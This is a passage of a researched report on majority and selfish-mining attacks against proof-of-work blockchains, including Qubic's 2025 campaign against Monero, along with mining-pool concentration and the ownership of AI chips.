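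The outside supply of hardware can also grow when another coin changes its rules. When Ethereum gave up proof of work in September 2022, its miners' graphics cards became available for other coins. Ethereum Classic was then the largest coin using Ethereum's old kind of puzzle, but a great deal of compatible hardware had no profitable use.

### Longer waits, checkpoints and late branches

Extra confirmations do not stop a majority attacker, who only has to pay to rent hash power for longer. When an attacker hit Bitcoin Gold in January 2020, Binance credited deposits after six confirmations and allowed withdrawals after twelve. The two reorganisations removed 14 and 15 blocks, just enough to get past both limits. Binance then raised its requirement for withdrawals to 20.

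Finance Magnates' *Bitcoin Gold Suffers 51% Attack, $72,000 in BTG Double Spend* reports Lovejoy's estimate that each reorganisation cost about $1,700 and earned about the same in block rewards. At that rate, eight more confirmations would add roughly $1,000 to the attacker's rental bill, but the attacker would recover most of it. Lovejoy concluded that waiting tens of blocks was still far from enough. Long waits may help more by giving people time to notice an attack, as they did on Vertcoin.

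Developers can also write into the software a checkpoint, a block that every accepted branch must contain. The Block's *Bitcoin Gold devs say they stopped an 'extremely long' block reorganization attack* (2020) describes how Bitcoin Gold's developers used one against an attacker who mined in secret for nearly ten days. The developers noticed early and privately sent exchanges and mining pools a new version with a checkpoint at block 640,650, the last honest block before the attack. When the attacker released more than 1,300 blocks on 10 July 2020, the updated nodes rejected them.

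The attacker was trying to collect over 8,000 coins, worth about $75,000. Block rewards alone would account for about that many, since 1,300 blocks at 6.25 coins each pay 8,125. The checkpoint took away this income, which is what makes majority attacks so cheap, and left the attacker with ten days of mining costs.

A checkpoint works because people trust the developers to choose the right history, which is the kind of authority Nakamoto wanted to avoid. The July checkpoint also had to stay secret until the attacker had spent the money. Anyone who ran the old version would have followed the attacker's branch, which had more work, and ended up on a different ledger from the exchanges.

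Ethereum Classic adopted an automatic defence in October 2020. The further back a rival branch split from the one a node was following, the more work the node required before switching to it, up to 31 times as much for a split several hours old. An attacker who secretly mined for half a day could therefore no longer win with a bare majority. But the rule depends on when each node first saw a branch. A node that has been offline, or that an attacker has isolated, may see the attacker's branch first and then require extra work before switching to the honest one.

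### Counterattacks

A victim can also rent hashrate and attack back. Moroz and colleagues studied this in 2020, and Budish gives an example. Suppose Alice's secret branch has eight blocks and replaces the public chain's seven, the first of which contained Alice's payment to Bob. Bob quickly rents a majority of the hashrate and extends the old chain from its seventh block. If the old chain reaches ten blocks before Alice's branch does, the nodes switch back to it and Bob gets his money back.

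Alice could respond by renting still more hashrate. Lovejoy explains that Moroz and colleagues expect her not to attack at all if two conditions hold. First, Bob must lose something besides the money if he gives in, such as his reputation if he is an exchange, while Alice, who is anonymous, does not. Second, the net cost of attacking must rise as the fight goes on, because hashrate gets more expensive or the coin loses value. Bob is then willing to fight for longer than the coins alone would justify, and Alice has no reason to attack because she can foresee this.

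There is some evidence that victims do counterattack. Lovejoy built a system that watches many coins for reorganisations, and soon after Moroz and colleagues published their paper, it recorded what he thinks were counterattacks on Bitcoin Gold. In *An empirical analysis of chain reorganizations and double-spend attacks* (2020), he concludes that counterattacking may be a workable defence against a profit-seeking attacker. Budish objects that every large user of the blockchain would have to be ready to launch a majority attack at any time. The defence also doesn't help small merchants who cannot afford such an attack.

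### Budish's condition

Budish asks how much a blockchain must pay its miners so that nobody gains by attacking it. The argument has three steps:

1. Miners join as long as mining is profitable, so in the long run they spend about as much on each block as it pays. Call this amount p.
2. An attacker has to do at least as much work as the honest miners for the length of the attack. If the attack takes k times the work that honest miners do for one block, it costs k × p.
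3. The attack is unprofitable only if this cost exceeds the gain, V. The reward per block must therefore satisfy p > V/k.

Suppose Alice spreads her payments over six blocks, and Bob and the other recipients wait for six confirmations. She has to replace at least 12 blocks. A bare majority of 51.2 percent of the hashrate is enough to succeed, but the attack takes 57 blocks' worth of time on average, and k is 59. Her cheapest choice is a 59 percent share, which costs about a third as much, with a k of 20, because the attack finishes in 14 blocks' time.

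With k at 20, the reward for each block must be at least 5 percent of what an attacker could gain. Security against a $1 billion attack would take $50 million per block, or $2.6 trillion a year. For a $40 billion attack, the annual cost would about equal the world's economic output in 2023. The required spending grows in proportion to the possible gain and continues whether or not anyone attacks. A bank, by contrast, can call on police who also protect other banks, and the threat of prison deters robbers at little extra cost.

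This is only the gross cost, because the attacker also collects block rewards. Budish proves that the net cost is zero if the attacker's machines are as efficient as everyone else's, the difficulty does not rise during the attack and the coin keeps its price. These assumptions are generous, but the net cost of the attacks on Bitcoin Gold and Vertcoin was close to zero. Bitcoin Gold's price even jumped after reports of the January 2020 attack (Bambrough, 2020, *Bitcoin Rival Suffers Devastating Attack*).

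Budish argues that Nakamoto made a mistake by treating security as a matter of thresholds alone. A company that runs ten database servers can reasonably ask how many may fail, because it decides who operates them. On an open network, anyone can buy or rent the majority of hashrate needed for an attack, so security also depends on whether the attack could earn more than that majority costs.

### Machines that lose their value

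Budish's condition seems to imply that Bitcoin is already unsafe. He estimates its reward at about $250,000 per block, and 20 times that is $5 million. Bitcoin users regularly move larger sums, yet nobody has attacked the network.

The usual reply is that attacking Bitcoin requires specialised machines with almost no other use. If an attack destroys confidence in Bitcoin, the machines become worthless, and the attacker loses their full price as well as a few hours' running costs. Budish accepts this reasoning and estimates that Bitcoin's machines are worth about $12.5 billion in total. An outsider would have to buy at least that much hardware to match them, which is 2,500 times the $5 million above. An insider who already owned half of the existing machines would risk half as much.

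Mining machines can lose their value faster than the coin does. Budish assumes that 60 percent of mining income pays for electricity and other running costs, and 40 percent pays for the machines. A permanent 20 percent fall in the price of bitcoin would then remove half of the income that pays for the machines and halve their value, and a permanent 40 percent fall would make them worthless.

This protection depends on the price falling. Ethereum Classic's coins were worth a total of $860 million just before the first attack of August 2020, $840 million before the second and $760 million before the third. Their value fell by only 12 percent in almost a month, and that includes the effect of other news as well as the first two attacks. An attack on Bitcoin would get far more attention, so its price might well fall further, but nobody knows by how much.

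The reply also fails for any attacker whose machines have another use. Someone who rents graphics cards for a night loses nothing if the coin collapses, and AI chips would still be useful after a seizure of power. Bitcoin's users could respond to an attack by changing the puzzle, which would make all existing machines worthless. But if ordinary hardware could solve the new puzzle, a second attacker would have no investment to lose. Budish quotes Buterin, who pointed out in 2016 that users can therefore use this defence only once.

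### Attackers who want the coin to collapse

An attacker may also want the coin's price to fall. Kroll, Davey and Felten named this a Goldfinger attack in 2013, after the James Bond villain who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own becomes more valuable. Rosenfeld had already suggested that someone might destroy Bitcoin to protect older financial systems or to profit from betting that its price would fall.

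The simplest such bet is a short sale. Alice borrows a bitcoin, sells it for $60,000, and buys one back for $30,000 after the price halves. She returns it to the lender and keeps $30,000. Futures and options let her make similar bets without borrowing coins.

Goldfinger attacks weaken the argument about specialised machines, because the collapse that ruins Alice's machines also makes her bet profitable. Budish put the value of open bitcoin futures in April 2024 at about $24 billion on the main cryptocurrency exchanges and $9 billion on the regulated Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Together, these were more than twice the estimated value of all Bitcoin's mining machines. Alice could not take one side of the whole market, but profits from a modest part of it might pay for a large share of her hardware. A hostile government might not need a profit.

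Counterattacks do not deter Alice either. Newman (2023) points out in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that Bob can recover his coins by restoring the old chain, but he cannot restore their price. Alice keeps her winnings from the bet even if she loses the fight over the chain, and Bob has less reason to pay for that fight because his coins are now worth little.

### Thirty percent and a bet on the price

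Farokhnia and Goharshady argued in 2024 that a Goldfinger attacker does not need a majority (quoted in *Sabotaging Bitcoin*, DSHR's Blog, 2025). Most recipients wait for six confirmations, so one reorganisation of six blocks could be enough to frighten the market. A miner with 30 percent of the hashrate will eventually manage one if it keeps trying. They estimated the hardware for a majority at $6.77 billion, and a smaller share would cost less. The yearly trade in bitcoin futures and options was more than a thousand times that $6.77 billion.

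That comparison exaggerates what an attacker could win, because the same contract can change hands many times a year. DSHR's Blog finds the attack close to impossible in practice for an outsider. To have 30 percent of the new total hashrate, the outsider would need to add machines equal to 43 percent of the existing hashrate. The order would take up about two years of spare production at Bitmain, which makes most of the world's mining machines. The machines would also need 9.5 gigawatts of electricity, nearly twice the planned capacity of Meta's giant data centre in Louisiana.

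The attacker would also struggle to place the bet. DSHR's Blog assumes that the attack lowers the price from $100,000 to $80,000 and that the attacker wants to earn twice the cost of the attack. The attacker would then need a short position of about $83 billion, while all open bitcoin options peaked at about $56 billion in the preceding year. If the price halved instead, a position of about $33 billion would earn as much. Exchanges may also refuse to pay such a large winner in full when the losers run out of money. Dubach, in *Bitcoin Security*, likewise doubts that the attacker could collect the expected profits.

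Timing is a weaker objection. DSHR's Blog allows 34 days for a 95 percent chance of success, and calculates that in each of nine months in 2025, a price rise would have wiped out a heavily leveraged short position before the month ended. But by Rosenfeld's figures, a miner with 30 percent of the hash rate has a 16 percent chance of reversing six confirmations at each attempt, so about 17 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At roughly three hours each, they would take two or three days, leaving much less time for the price to rise.

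A pool that already has 30 percent of the hashrate would not have to buy machines, but others would soon notice that its blocks were missing. Such a pool normally finds about 43 blocks a day, and the chance of it finding none in a run of 18 blocks (about three hours) is 0.2 percent. Exchanges could then stop accepting deposits, although public alarm might also push the price down, which would benefit the attacker.

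### Bribing small miners

An attacker can also pay existing miners to join in. Qubic's 2025 campaign against Monero, for example, attracted miners with higher pay. Newman shows that small miners would accept bribes far smaller than the future income they would lose if an attack destroyed Bitcoin, because each of them has so little influence on the outcome.

Suppose Carol has 0.1 percent of Bitcoin's hashrate and expects to earn $30 million from it over the next three years. She loses this income if the attack succeeds, whether or not she took part. If her participation raises the attack's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, joining costs her only $30,000 on average. The attacker can therefore recruit her with a slightly larger bribe, plus compensation for the block rewards she misses during the attack. With 1,000 miners like Carol, the attacker pays about $30 million to destroy $30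 billion of their future income.

Newman designs a payment schedule that makes joining the attack the best choice for every small miner after each block, whatever has happened so far. The bribes are large while the outcome is uncertain, when one miner's choice could be decisive, and shrink as success becomes more likely. In one example, the attacker wants to reverse 150 blocks, about a day's worth, and bribes miners who together have 60 percent of the hashrate, none with more than 5 percent. The expected cost is about $310 million at 2023 prices, and the attack is almost certain to succeed.

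The attacker has to promise much more than that, because the payments could reach $60 billion in the worst case. Miners would join only if they believed the attacker could pay. Newman suggests insurance might cover this unlikely case, but it is hard to imagine who would sell it. The organisers would also risk prosecution for market manipulation, at least in the United States.

Newman doubts that loyalty to Bitcoin would keep miners from joining an attack. When F2Pool altered timestamps on Ethereum for extra rewards, its miners did not leave in large numbers. Large miners have more reason to refuse a bribe, because their choice affects the outcome more and they would bear more of the damage. According to Newman, two miners with 15 percent of the hashrate each could together stop one version of the attack. But a pool operator who keeps only 1 percent of the pool's profits has little future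 income to lose, and may accept a small bribe to commit the whole pool's hashrate.

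## Monero in 2025: a claimed majority and the share that was measured

Monero is a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom and how much. Its mining puzzle suits ordinary processors, so people can mine it without specialised machines. In August 2025 Qubic, a much smaller blockchain project, announced that it had taken over more than half of Monero's hashrate. Researchers who later counted the blocks found an average share of less than a quarter, but Qubic still rewrote 18 blocks of Monero's history.

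### Higher pay for Monero's miners

Qubic presents its mining as useful AI computation. Its founder, Sergey Ivancheglo, had co-founded the cryptocurrency IOTA. In 2025 Qubic also began directing its members' machines to mine Monero. It sold the Monero they earned and used the proceeds to pay miners bonuses and to buy and destroy its own token, QUBIC. Because Qubic paid its miners in QUBIC, it could offer more than ordinary Monero mining for as long as people kept buying the token. A Qubic press release, published as Digital Money Box's *Qubic Just Mined Monero And Redefined What Proof of Work Can Be*, advertised a profit of $14.20 in one week and called QUBIC the most profitable coin to mine.

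The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* (2025) reports that Qubic's share of Monero's hashrate rose from under 2 percent in mid-May to over 27 percent in July. Monero's supporters then organised a boycott. By late July the share had fallen to between 10 and 15 percent, according to an analyst in DL News' *Monero miners lampoon Qubic's thwarted 51% attack as publicity stunt*. The same article puts the July peak at up to 40 percent, so these early figures are rough.

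Ivancheglo said Qubic would aim for 51 percent between 2 and 31 August, as an "economic demo" without malicious intent. He also said Qubic would stop reporting its hashrate after 2 August, which removed the simplest way for outsiders to check its share.

Estimates of what a majority would cost differed enormously. The analyst, Dan Dadybayo, told The Block that Monero's miners together earned about $130,000 a day and that $7,000 to $10,000 a day would buy control. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, put the cost at $75 million a day, according to CryptoRank. By Budish's reasoning, matching the honest miners should cost about what they earn, and Guillemet's figure is more than 500 times that. Dadybayo's figure is plausible only as a bonus paid to miners on top of their normal mining income, which is roughly how Qubic recruited them.

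### The announced takeover

Qubic announced its success on 12 August. Its sponsored release in The Defiant, *Qubic Overtakes Monero's Hash Rate in Live "51% Takeover Demo"*, claimed over 51 percent of the hashrate, but also said that Qubic had used selfish mining and that this works with as little as 33 to 40 percent. Some security experts accepted the claim, and the founder of the security firm SlowMist cited a share of 52.36 percent at one point.

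Others doubted the claimed majority from the start. According to The Defiant, Riccardo Spagni, a former lead maintainer of Monero, argued that a pool with a real majority would keep mining, collect the rewards and drive everyone else out. Analysts at BitMEX Research pointed out that the reorganisation Qubic had caused was only six blocks deep, and they saw no evidence of a double spend.

Qubic's own results fit a minority share better than a majority. According to ChainCatcher's *Qubic Releases Monero 51% Attack Experiment Report*, Qubic said it had mined 80 percent of Monero's blocks within two hours, orphaned 60 blocks and earned about 750 monero. Each block pays 0.6 monero, so earning 750 takes about 1,250 blocks. Monero adds only about 60 blocks in two hours, so the income must cover a longer period. If that period was one of Qubic's weekly payment rounds, in which Monero adds about 5,040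 blocks, Qubic mined about a quarter of them.

The Qubic community commissioned the first independent count, hiring Deshe, a freelance blockchain consultant and one of its harshest critics, to examine 24 hours of blocks up to noon on 12 August. Deshe used a publicly verifiable proof from Qubic's wallet and found, in *The Qubic Minority Report*, that Qubic had mined exactly 250 of the 699 accepted blocks, or 36 percent.

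Deshe concluded that Qubic had at least 28 percent of the hashrate and that a majority was "implausible". The estimate is a minimum because selfish mining can raise a miner's share of accepted blocks above its share of hashrate. Eyal and Sirer's formula implies that a miner with 36 percent of accepted blocks has about 28.5 percent of the hashrate if all honest miners build on its block in a tie (γ = 1) and about 34.6 percent if none do (γ = 0). Later measurements put γ near zero, so Qubic's share of the hashrate that day was probably close to 34.6 percent.

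### Finding Qubic's blocks

Monero pays each mining reward to a one-time address, so a block does not reveal who mined it. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) therefore combines several kinds of evidence from August to mid-October. Lee and Kim collected blocks from Monero nodes and recorded every five seconds which block Qubic's pool told its miners to extend. They also obtained records that two Monero users, Sergei Chernykh and the pseudonymous DataHoarder, had captured from Qubic's network traffic.

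Qubic's blocks had a recognisable pattern in a field that miners can fill as they like. Lee and Kim used this pattern to attribute 13,000 blocks to Qubic, and the captured traffic confirmed all but 11 of them. The traffic also revealed 782 blocks that the pattern had missed, bringing the total to 13,782 out of 58,944. After each weekly round, Qubic published a key that lets anyone identify the rewards its wallet received, and these keys supported the result.

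The evidence is weaker for August, when Qubic made its claim, because Lee and Kim started their own recordings only in late September. For the earlier weeks they relied on data from other people's nodes, which may have missed some orphaned blocks. These gaps could shift the estimates a little but could hardly hide a lasting majority.

### One hour above half, no day above half

Lee and Kim estimate Qubic's hashrate share from its share of all blocks found, including orphans. The estimate averaged 23.38 percent over the whole period. The hourly share approached or exceeded 50 percent in several short intervals, but the daily and weekly shares never reached 51 percent.

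An hourly figure is a poor guide to hashrate because Monero adds only about 30 blocks an hour. A miner with a steady 35 percent of the hashrate has about a 3 percent chance of finding more than half the blocks in a given hour by luck alone. Over a day, it has roughly an even chance of appearing to have a majority in at least one hour. In a half-hour window, with only 15 blocks, the chance of an apparent majority is 11 percent. Over a full day of 720 blocks, the miner would find 252 on average and practically never more than 360, which is half.

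Deshe plotted Qubic's share over a moving window of about an hour and judged that the peaks were normal variation for a miner with about 35 percent of the hashrate. But some peaks in the later data may have been real surges. A developer told DL News in July that Qubic's hashrate had "wildly fluctuated".

Longer windows can hide a brief majority. A miner with 30 percent of the hashrate for 22 hours and 60 percent for the other two averages 32.5 percent for the day. Those two hours would be enough to reverse a payment with ten confirmations, which take about 20 minutes on Monero. An exchange checking whether its deposits are safe therefore needs a short window and must accept false alarms. A claim to have taken over a blockchain should still hold up when the hashrate is measured over days.

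### Ten withholding periods and the one-third threshold

Qubic mined selfishly only some of the time. To find those times, Lee and Kim looked for runs of at least four hours with two or more orphans in every hour, then joined runs that were close together. This gave ten periods totaling 430 hours, across which Qubic's share averaged 28.33 percent.

Qubic's tie share γ, the fraction of other miners' hashrate that mined on its block in a tie, was close to zero. Its blocks usually had earlier timestamps than the blocks they competed with but reached other nodes later. At γ = 0, selfish mining should be profitable only above one third of the hashrate. The table lists the ten periods by Qubic's share of blocks found, along with the share of accepted blocks that Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts.

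| Period | Share of blocks found | Share of accepted blocks | Formula with γ = 0 | Accepted blocks, all miners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.3% | 28.0% | 44.0% | 132 |
| 1 | 35.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 508 |
| 9 | 34.4% | 34.4% | 35.3% | 617 |
| 3 | 33.8% | 35.9% | 34.2% | 326 |
| 4 | 33.7% | 33.3% | 34.0% | 507 |
| 7 | 32.6% | 31.2% | 32.0% | 634 |
| 6 | 32.2% | 30.8% | 31.3% | 769 |
| 5 | 31.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 605 |
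| 8 | 26.1% | 22.9% | 21.0% | 7,429 |
| 10 | 23.8% | 19.1% | 17.9% | 1,053 |

In all five periods below one third, Qubic's share of accepted blocks was smaller than its share of blocks found. In the five periods above one third, its share of accepted blocks was larger in two, equal in one and smaller in two. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but these results are weak evidence for a threshold at exactly one third.

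Most of the periods are too short and too close to the one-third threshold to show whether hashrate was above or below it. The share of blocks found only estimates hashrate, with a standard error of around two percentage points in a period of 500 or 600 blocks, and six of the ten periods lie within one standard error of one third. The gains were also tiny, at about 14 blocks in period 1 and seven in period 3. If gains were unrelated to hashrate, both periods would still be among the five with the highest shares about two times in nine.

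Luck in ties probably explains much of those two gains. With γ at zero, Qubic should win a tie only when it finds the next block itself, which is about a third of the time, but it won 49 percent of its ties in period 1 and 60 percent in period 3. The theory also explains little of the large loss in period 2. Qubic lost all 14 of that period's ties, and its miners repeatedly found two blocks on the same parent, which wastes one of them. Lee and Kim suspect that the pool was failing to coordinate its machines.

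Periods 8 and 10 are the only ones far from the threshold, and period 8 is longer than all the others combined. They support the claim that a poorly connected miner with about a quarter of the hashrate loses revenue by selfish mining. In both periods Qubic lost less than the formula predicts, perhaps because it published some blocks honestly.

Qubic also changed its strategy during the campaign. In periods 1, 3 and 4 it mostly released its branch when it was one block ahead, as Eyal and Sirer's selfish miner does. In period 8 it often released with a lead of two, which avoids the risk of a tie but gives up the chance to orphan more blocks. Lee and Kim calculate that, at Qubic's average share, a cautious strategy like this earns 23.7 percent of accepted blocks and the standard one earns 24.6 percent, while honest mining would have earned 28.3 percent.

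### A 4 percent loss

These comparisons leave out the main reason selfish mining is supposed to be profitable, which is that it lowers the mining difficulty. Bitcoin's difficulty changes every two weeks, but Monero's changes with every block, based on a window of recent ones. A Monero miner can therefore withhold blocks for a while and then mine honestly while the difficulty is still reduced, without waiting weeks for an adjustment.

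To measure this benefit, Lee and Kim put the missing blocks back into the record and recalculated the difficulty. The actual difficulty was lower, which gave Qubic about 462 extra blocks in the gaps after the withholding periods. Even so, Qubic had 11,045 accepted blocks across the periods and gaps, while honest mining at the same hashrate should have earned 11,505. The shortfall of 460 blocks, or 4.0 percent, was worth about $80,000 at the mid-October price. Lee and Kim tested 80 variations of their definition of a withholding period, and Qubic's return during the periods was below its share of hashrate in all of them.

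Qubic may have had other reasons to continue. Publicity is a likelier motive, at least at first, than profiting from a fall in Monero's price, as a Goldfinger attacker would. QUBIC had risen more than 70 percent in the two weeks before DL News reported on the boycott, when Qubic had announced a takeover but not yet attempted one. From 1 August to 17 October, QUBIC lost 43.2 percent, while Monero dipped about 20 percent below its starting price but ended only 1.0 percent lower.

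### The reorganisation of 14 September

The six-block reorganisation in August did little harm because Monero makes recipients wait ten blocks before spending new coins. On 14 September Qubic released a branch that replaced 18 blocks, the deepest reorganisation in Monero's history. The reorganisation invalidated about 115 payments by other people, which an attacker could not have done on Bitcoin.

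This happened because of how Monero protects privacy. Each payment refers to 16 coins, one real and 15 decoys, by their positions in a running count of all coins ever created. The payer's signature covers all 16. When a new branch arranges recent payments in a different order, the same positions point to different coins and the signature no longer matches. The ten-block wait normally prevents this because short reorganisations never reach the coins a payment may use, but a branch of 18 blocks does reach them.

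The payers kept their coins and could pay again, but doing so reduced their privacy. A second attempt uses the same real coin with new decoys, so anyone who compares the two payments can see which coin appears in both. Another 456 payments from the replaced blocks went into the new branch without trouble, and by late September no merchant had publicly reported a double spend.

Qubic did not need a majority of the hashrate to cause the reorganization. It found 20 blocks in 66 minutes, which a miner with 40 percent of the hashrate has about a 5 percent chance of doing in any 66-minute period, and a miner with 35 percent about a 1.5 percent chance. Qubic had been withholding blocks for weeks, so it had many chances to get such a run. Yet *Monero Suffers Deepest-Ever Blockchain Reorganization, Invalidating 118 Transactions* (2025) reported the next day that in August Qubic had acquired over half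 of Monero's mining power. The transaction count in its title is an early one and slightly too high.

### Monitoring and countermeasures

Besides boycotting the pool, Monero's supporters connected their own computers to Qubic's network and recorded the tasks it sent to miners and the solutions that came back. When they could reconstruct a complete hidden block, they tried to broadcast it before Qubic planned to, so that Qubic would gain nothing by hiding it. But Monero's software had no way to coordinate nodes around these early broadcasts, which made it hard to turn them into a reliable defence.

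Qubic responded by encrypting the solutions. Its first method was simple enough for observers to recover the key, so Qubic changed methods and began replacing its keys regularly. It then left the payments out of the blocks it sent to miners and revealed them only when it released the blocks. Observers could no longer rebuild a block in time, although they could still identify it afterwards. These measures also made Qubic's network more centralised, because a few machines now had to control the distribution of work. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the early broadcasts ever changed which branch won or reduced Qubic's rewards.

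### Proposed defences and what changed by late 2026

Monero's developers discussed several changes to the software in August and September 2025. In *Selfish mining mitigations (Publish or Perish)*, tevador proposed that nodes consider whether blocks arrived on time when choosing between branches, so that a miner who hides a block risks losing it, though this cannot stop a miner with a majority. tevador estimated the attacking pool's share at around 33 percent and warned that any pool above 25 percent could cause disruption. Spagni suggested that honest pools watch the tasks Qubic sends out and mine on top of its hidden blocks, which would take away its lead. But the honest pools would then be extending the attacker's branch, and the method fails if Qubic withholds the payments in its blocks.

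The quickest option was a rolling version of the checkpoint that had saved Bitcoin Gold. Monero's core team would regularly publish a new checkpoint through the internet's domain-name system, and participating pools would enforce it. According to *Monero community input needed*, the code had existed since 2014, but most of the large honest pools would have to switch it on. The pools would in effect be a majority colluding against a minority miner. The appeal acknowledges that Monero would become less decentralised and that its nodes would temporarily stop following the chain with the most work.

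Monero does not appear to have activated any of these defences by December 2026. *Monero Roadmap 2026* (Nakamura, 2026) gave August 2026 as the target for its next hard fork, but that upgrade is about privacy and replaces the 15 decoys with every coin on the blockchain. This would stop observers from comparing two sets of decoys, but a reorganisation deeper than ten blocks would invalidate every payment beyond that depth. In September 2025, about half of such payments survived because none of their decoys came from the replaced blocks.

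Monero's hashrate has grown, however. EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026) gives 7.17 billion guesses per second for late October 2026. In August 2025, people who believed Qubic had a majority put its hashrate at 2.65 billion, or 53 percent of the total. The same hashrate would be 37 percent of the October 2026 total. This growth makes a majority more expensive, but Monero's puzzle still runs on ordinary processors, whose owners can move to whichever project pays best. Deshe regards this ability to move as Monero's real weakness and would prefer a puzzle that needs specialised machines.

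### A false alarm and a missed attack

An exchange that protected itself only against a majority would have reacted in August 2025 if it believed Qubic's claim to have one, although Qubic did not mine a majority of the blocks on any full day. If the exchange had then switched to counting blocks by the day, it would have seen no majority in September either, and would have kept accepting deposits while Qubic prepared to replace 18 blocks.

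During the ten withholding periods, about 15 percent of the blocks other miners found became orphans, so those miners lost money even though Qubic did not profit. Qubic lost a larger fraction of its own blocks, about 25 percent. Both the number of orphans and the depth of reorganisations had risen by mid-August, a month before the deepest reorganisation, and an exchange could have seen this without knowing Qubic's share.

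## Whose share is counted: mining pools and rented AI chips

Qubic's members owned the machines it used to mine Monero, and its share of the hashrate fell by about half in the weeks after Monero's supporters organised a boycott. An actor's share can mean the computing power it owns, the power it directs, or the power that nobody else could take away from it. These amounts can differ greatly, both for Bitcoin's mining machines and for AI chips.

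### Pool operators and machine owners

Suppose Carol has 0.01 percent of Bitcoin's hashrate. Mining alone, she would find a block about every ten weeks on average, with a 7 percent chance of finding none in half a year. So she joins a pool, which pays her a small but steady income. The pool's operator assembles a block that includes the address receiving the reward and sends it to all members. Carol's machines work on the puzzle and send back near misses to prove how much work they have done. If she finds a winning number, she cannot keep the reward, because the block pays the pool and changing the address would invalidate her answer.

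The operator therefore decides which payments go into the block and which branch Carol's machines extend, even though she owns them. She can end the operator's control by entering another pool's address in her machines' settings. Switching takes minutes and costs her almost nothing, because other pools pay about as much for the same guesses.

A miner has to notice a problem before she can react to it. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) recommends pools such as Ocean, where miners can build their own blocks. Yet even Ocean pointed some members' machines at the BIP-110 branch without the members' knowledge.

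### GHash.io in 2014

In January 2014, GHash.io, a mining pool owned by the exchange CEX.IO, reached 42 percent of Bitcoin's hashrate. According to CoinDesk (2014), the operators temporarily stopped accepting new independent mining facilities, many miners left, and the pool's share dropped within a day. But the share recovered, and in June the pool briefly controlled more than half of the hashrate, as Garratt and Hayes (2014) recount on a Federal Reserve Bank of New York blog.

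The price of bitcoin fell by as much as 11 percent in 12 hours. *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014), on Princeton University's CITP Blog, warned that a majority miner could in principle declare that it owned a million new coins. Several readers objected that a majority could do much less than this. They were right about the coins, because nodes would reject any block containing them.

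CEX.IO responded by publicly promising never to launch a majority attack, as CoinDesk's *Ghash.io* reported. Its chief information officer, Jeffrey Smith, argued that the company had invested too much in Bitcoin to gain from one. This is Nakamoto's argument about the greedy attacker, and it held in this case. No attack followed, miners left the pool again, and by 17 July its share had fallen to 33 percent.

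That month the pool also promised to stay below 39.99 percent and invited other pools to do the same, according to Finance Magnates' *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit*. SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014) pointed out that the pool had already promised to stay under 40 percent and broken that promise in June.

A pool that kept to the cap would stay below the sharp threshold at one half, but it could still do a lot of damage. A reply on the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist (2014) pointed out that 40 percent of the hashrate gives an attacker about an even chance of reversing a payment with six confirmations. The cap is also above the one-third threshold for selfish mining.

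The miners who left GHash.io were reacting to its size, which anyone could look up. They might have been too slow to stop an actual attack. Suppose a pool with 51 percent of the hashrate starts a rival chain from six blocks behind, and all its members leave after one day. The pool has about a 64 percent chance of overtaking the public chain before they leave. Members could detect the attack sooner, because every task contains the hash of the previous block and they can check whether that block has been published. A Vertcoin miner caught the 2019 attack in much this way, but most machine owners probably never check.

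### The largest pools in 2026

Bitcoin's two largest pools are the American pool Foundry and AntPool, which belongs to the mining-machine maker Bitmain. The October figures below come from Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*, and the spring figures come from one of its earlier snapshots.

| Pool | Share of blocks, spring 2026 | Share of blocks, early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 31.6% | 26.6% |
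| AntPool | 15.3% | 21.0% |
| F2Pool | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| ViaBTC | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| SpiderPool | 10.7% | 7.0% |

Each column covers about a week, or roughly 1,000 blocks, so luck alone typically moves the largest shares by more than a percentage point. AntPool's rise of nearly six points is too large to be mostly luck, so some miners had probably switched pools.

Foundry and AntPool together mined 47.6 percent of the blocks in October. But this count relies on the name tag and payout address that each pool puts in its blocks, and b10c has evidence that some of the names are misleading. Several smaller pools send their members blocks that look very similar to AntPool's. Observers suspect that these pools pass on AntPool's work and replace the tag and address with their own. If so, AntPool chooses the payments in their blocks too.

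In April 2025, b10c listed ten pools as probable members of this group. Five of them appear in the October figures: SecPool, Luxor, BTC.com, Braiins and Binance Pool. Counting these five with AntPool raises its share from 21 to about 32 percent, ahead of Foundry. The two leaders' combined share rises from 48 to 58 percent. The links are an inference, and some may have ended since 2025. b10c estimated the group's share at about 40 percent in the first half of 2024, when only about a quarter of the blocks carried AntPool's name.

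Hidden links between mining pools matter even when their combined share is well below half of the hashrate, because an attacker's chance of reversing a transaction with six confirmations rises steeply between 20 and 30 percent. An exchange that looked only at the pool names on the blocks could underestimate its risk several times over.

A pool's share also doesn't show how easily it could lose that share. b10c thinks some large American mining companies could probably leave Foundry and mine alone. MARA Pool mined only 3.8 percent of blocks in October, but it is private, so it has no outside members who could leave.

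### AI chips by owner and by user

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad. IAPS's higher figure for China was a share of AI supercomputing capacity.

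The companies that develop the best-known AI models don't always own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but their AI laboratories have to share them with other parts of the company, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates separately how much compute each developer used at the end of 2025. The last column below shows the central estimates divided by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's reference figure for all AI compute then in operation.

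| Developer | Central estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7% |
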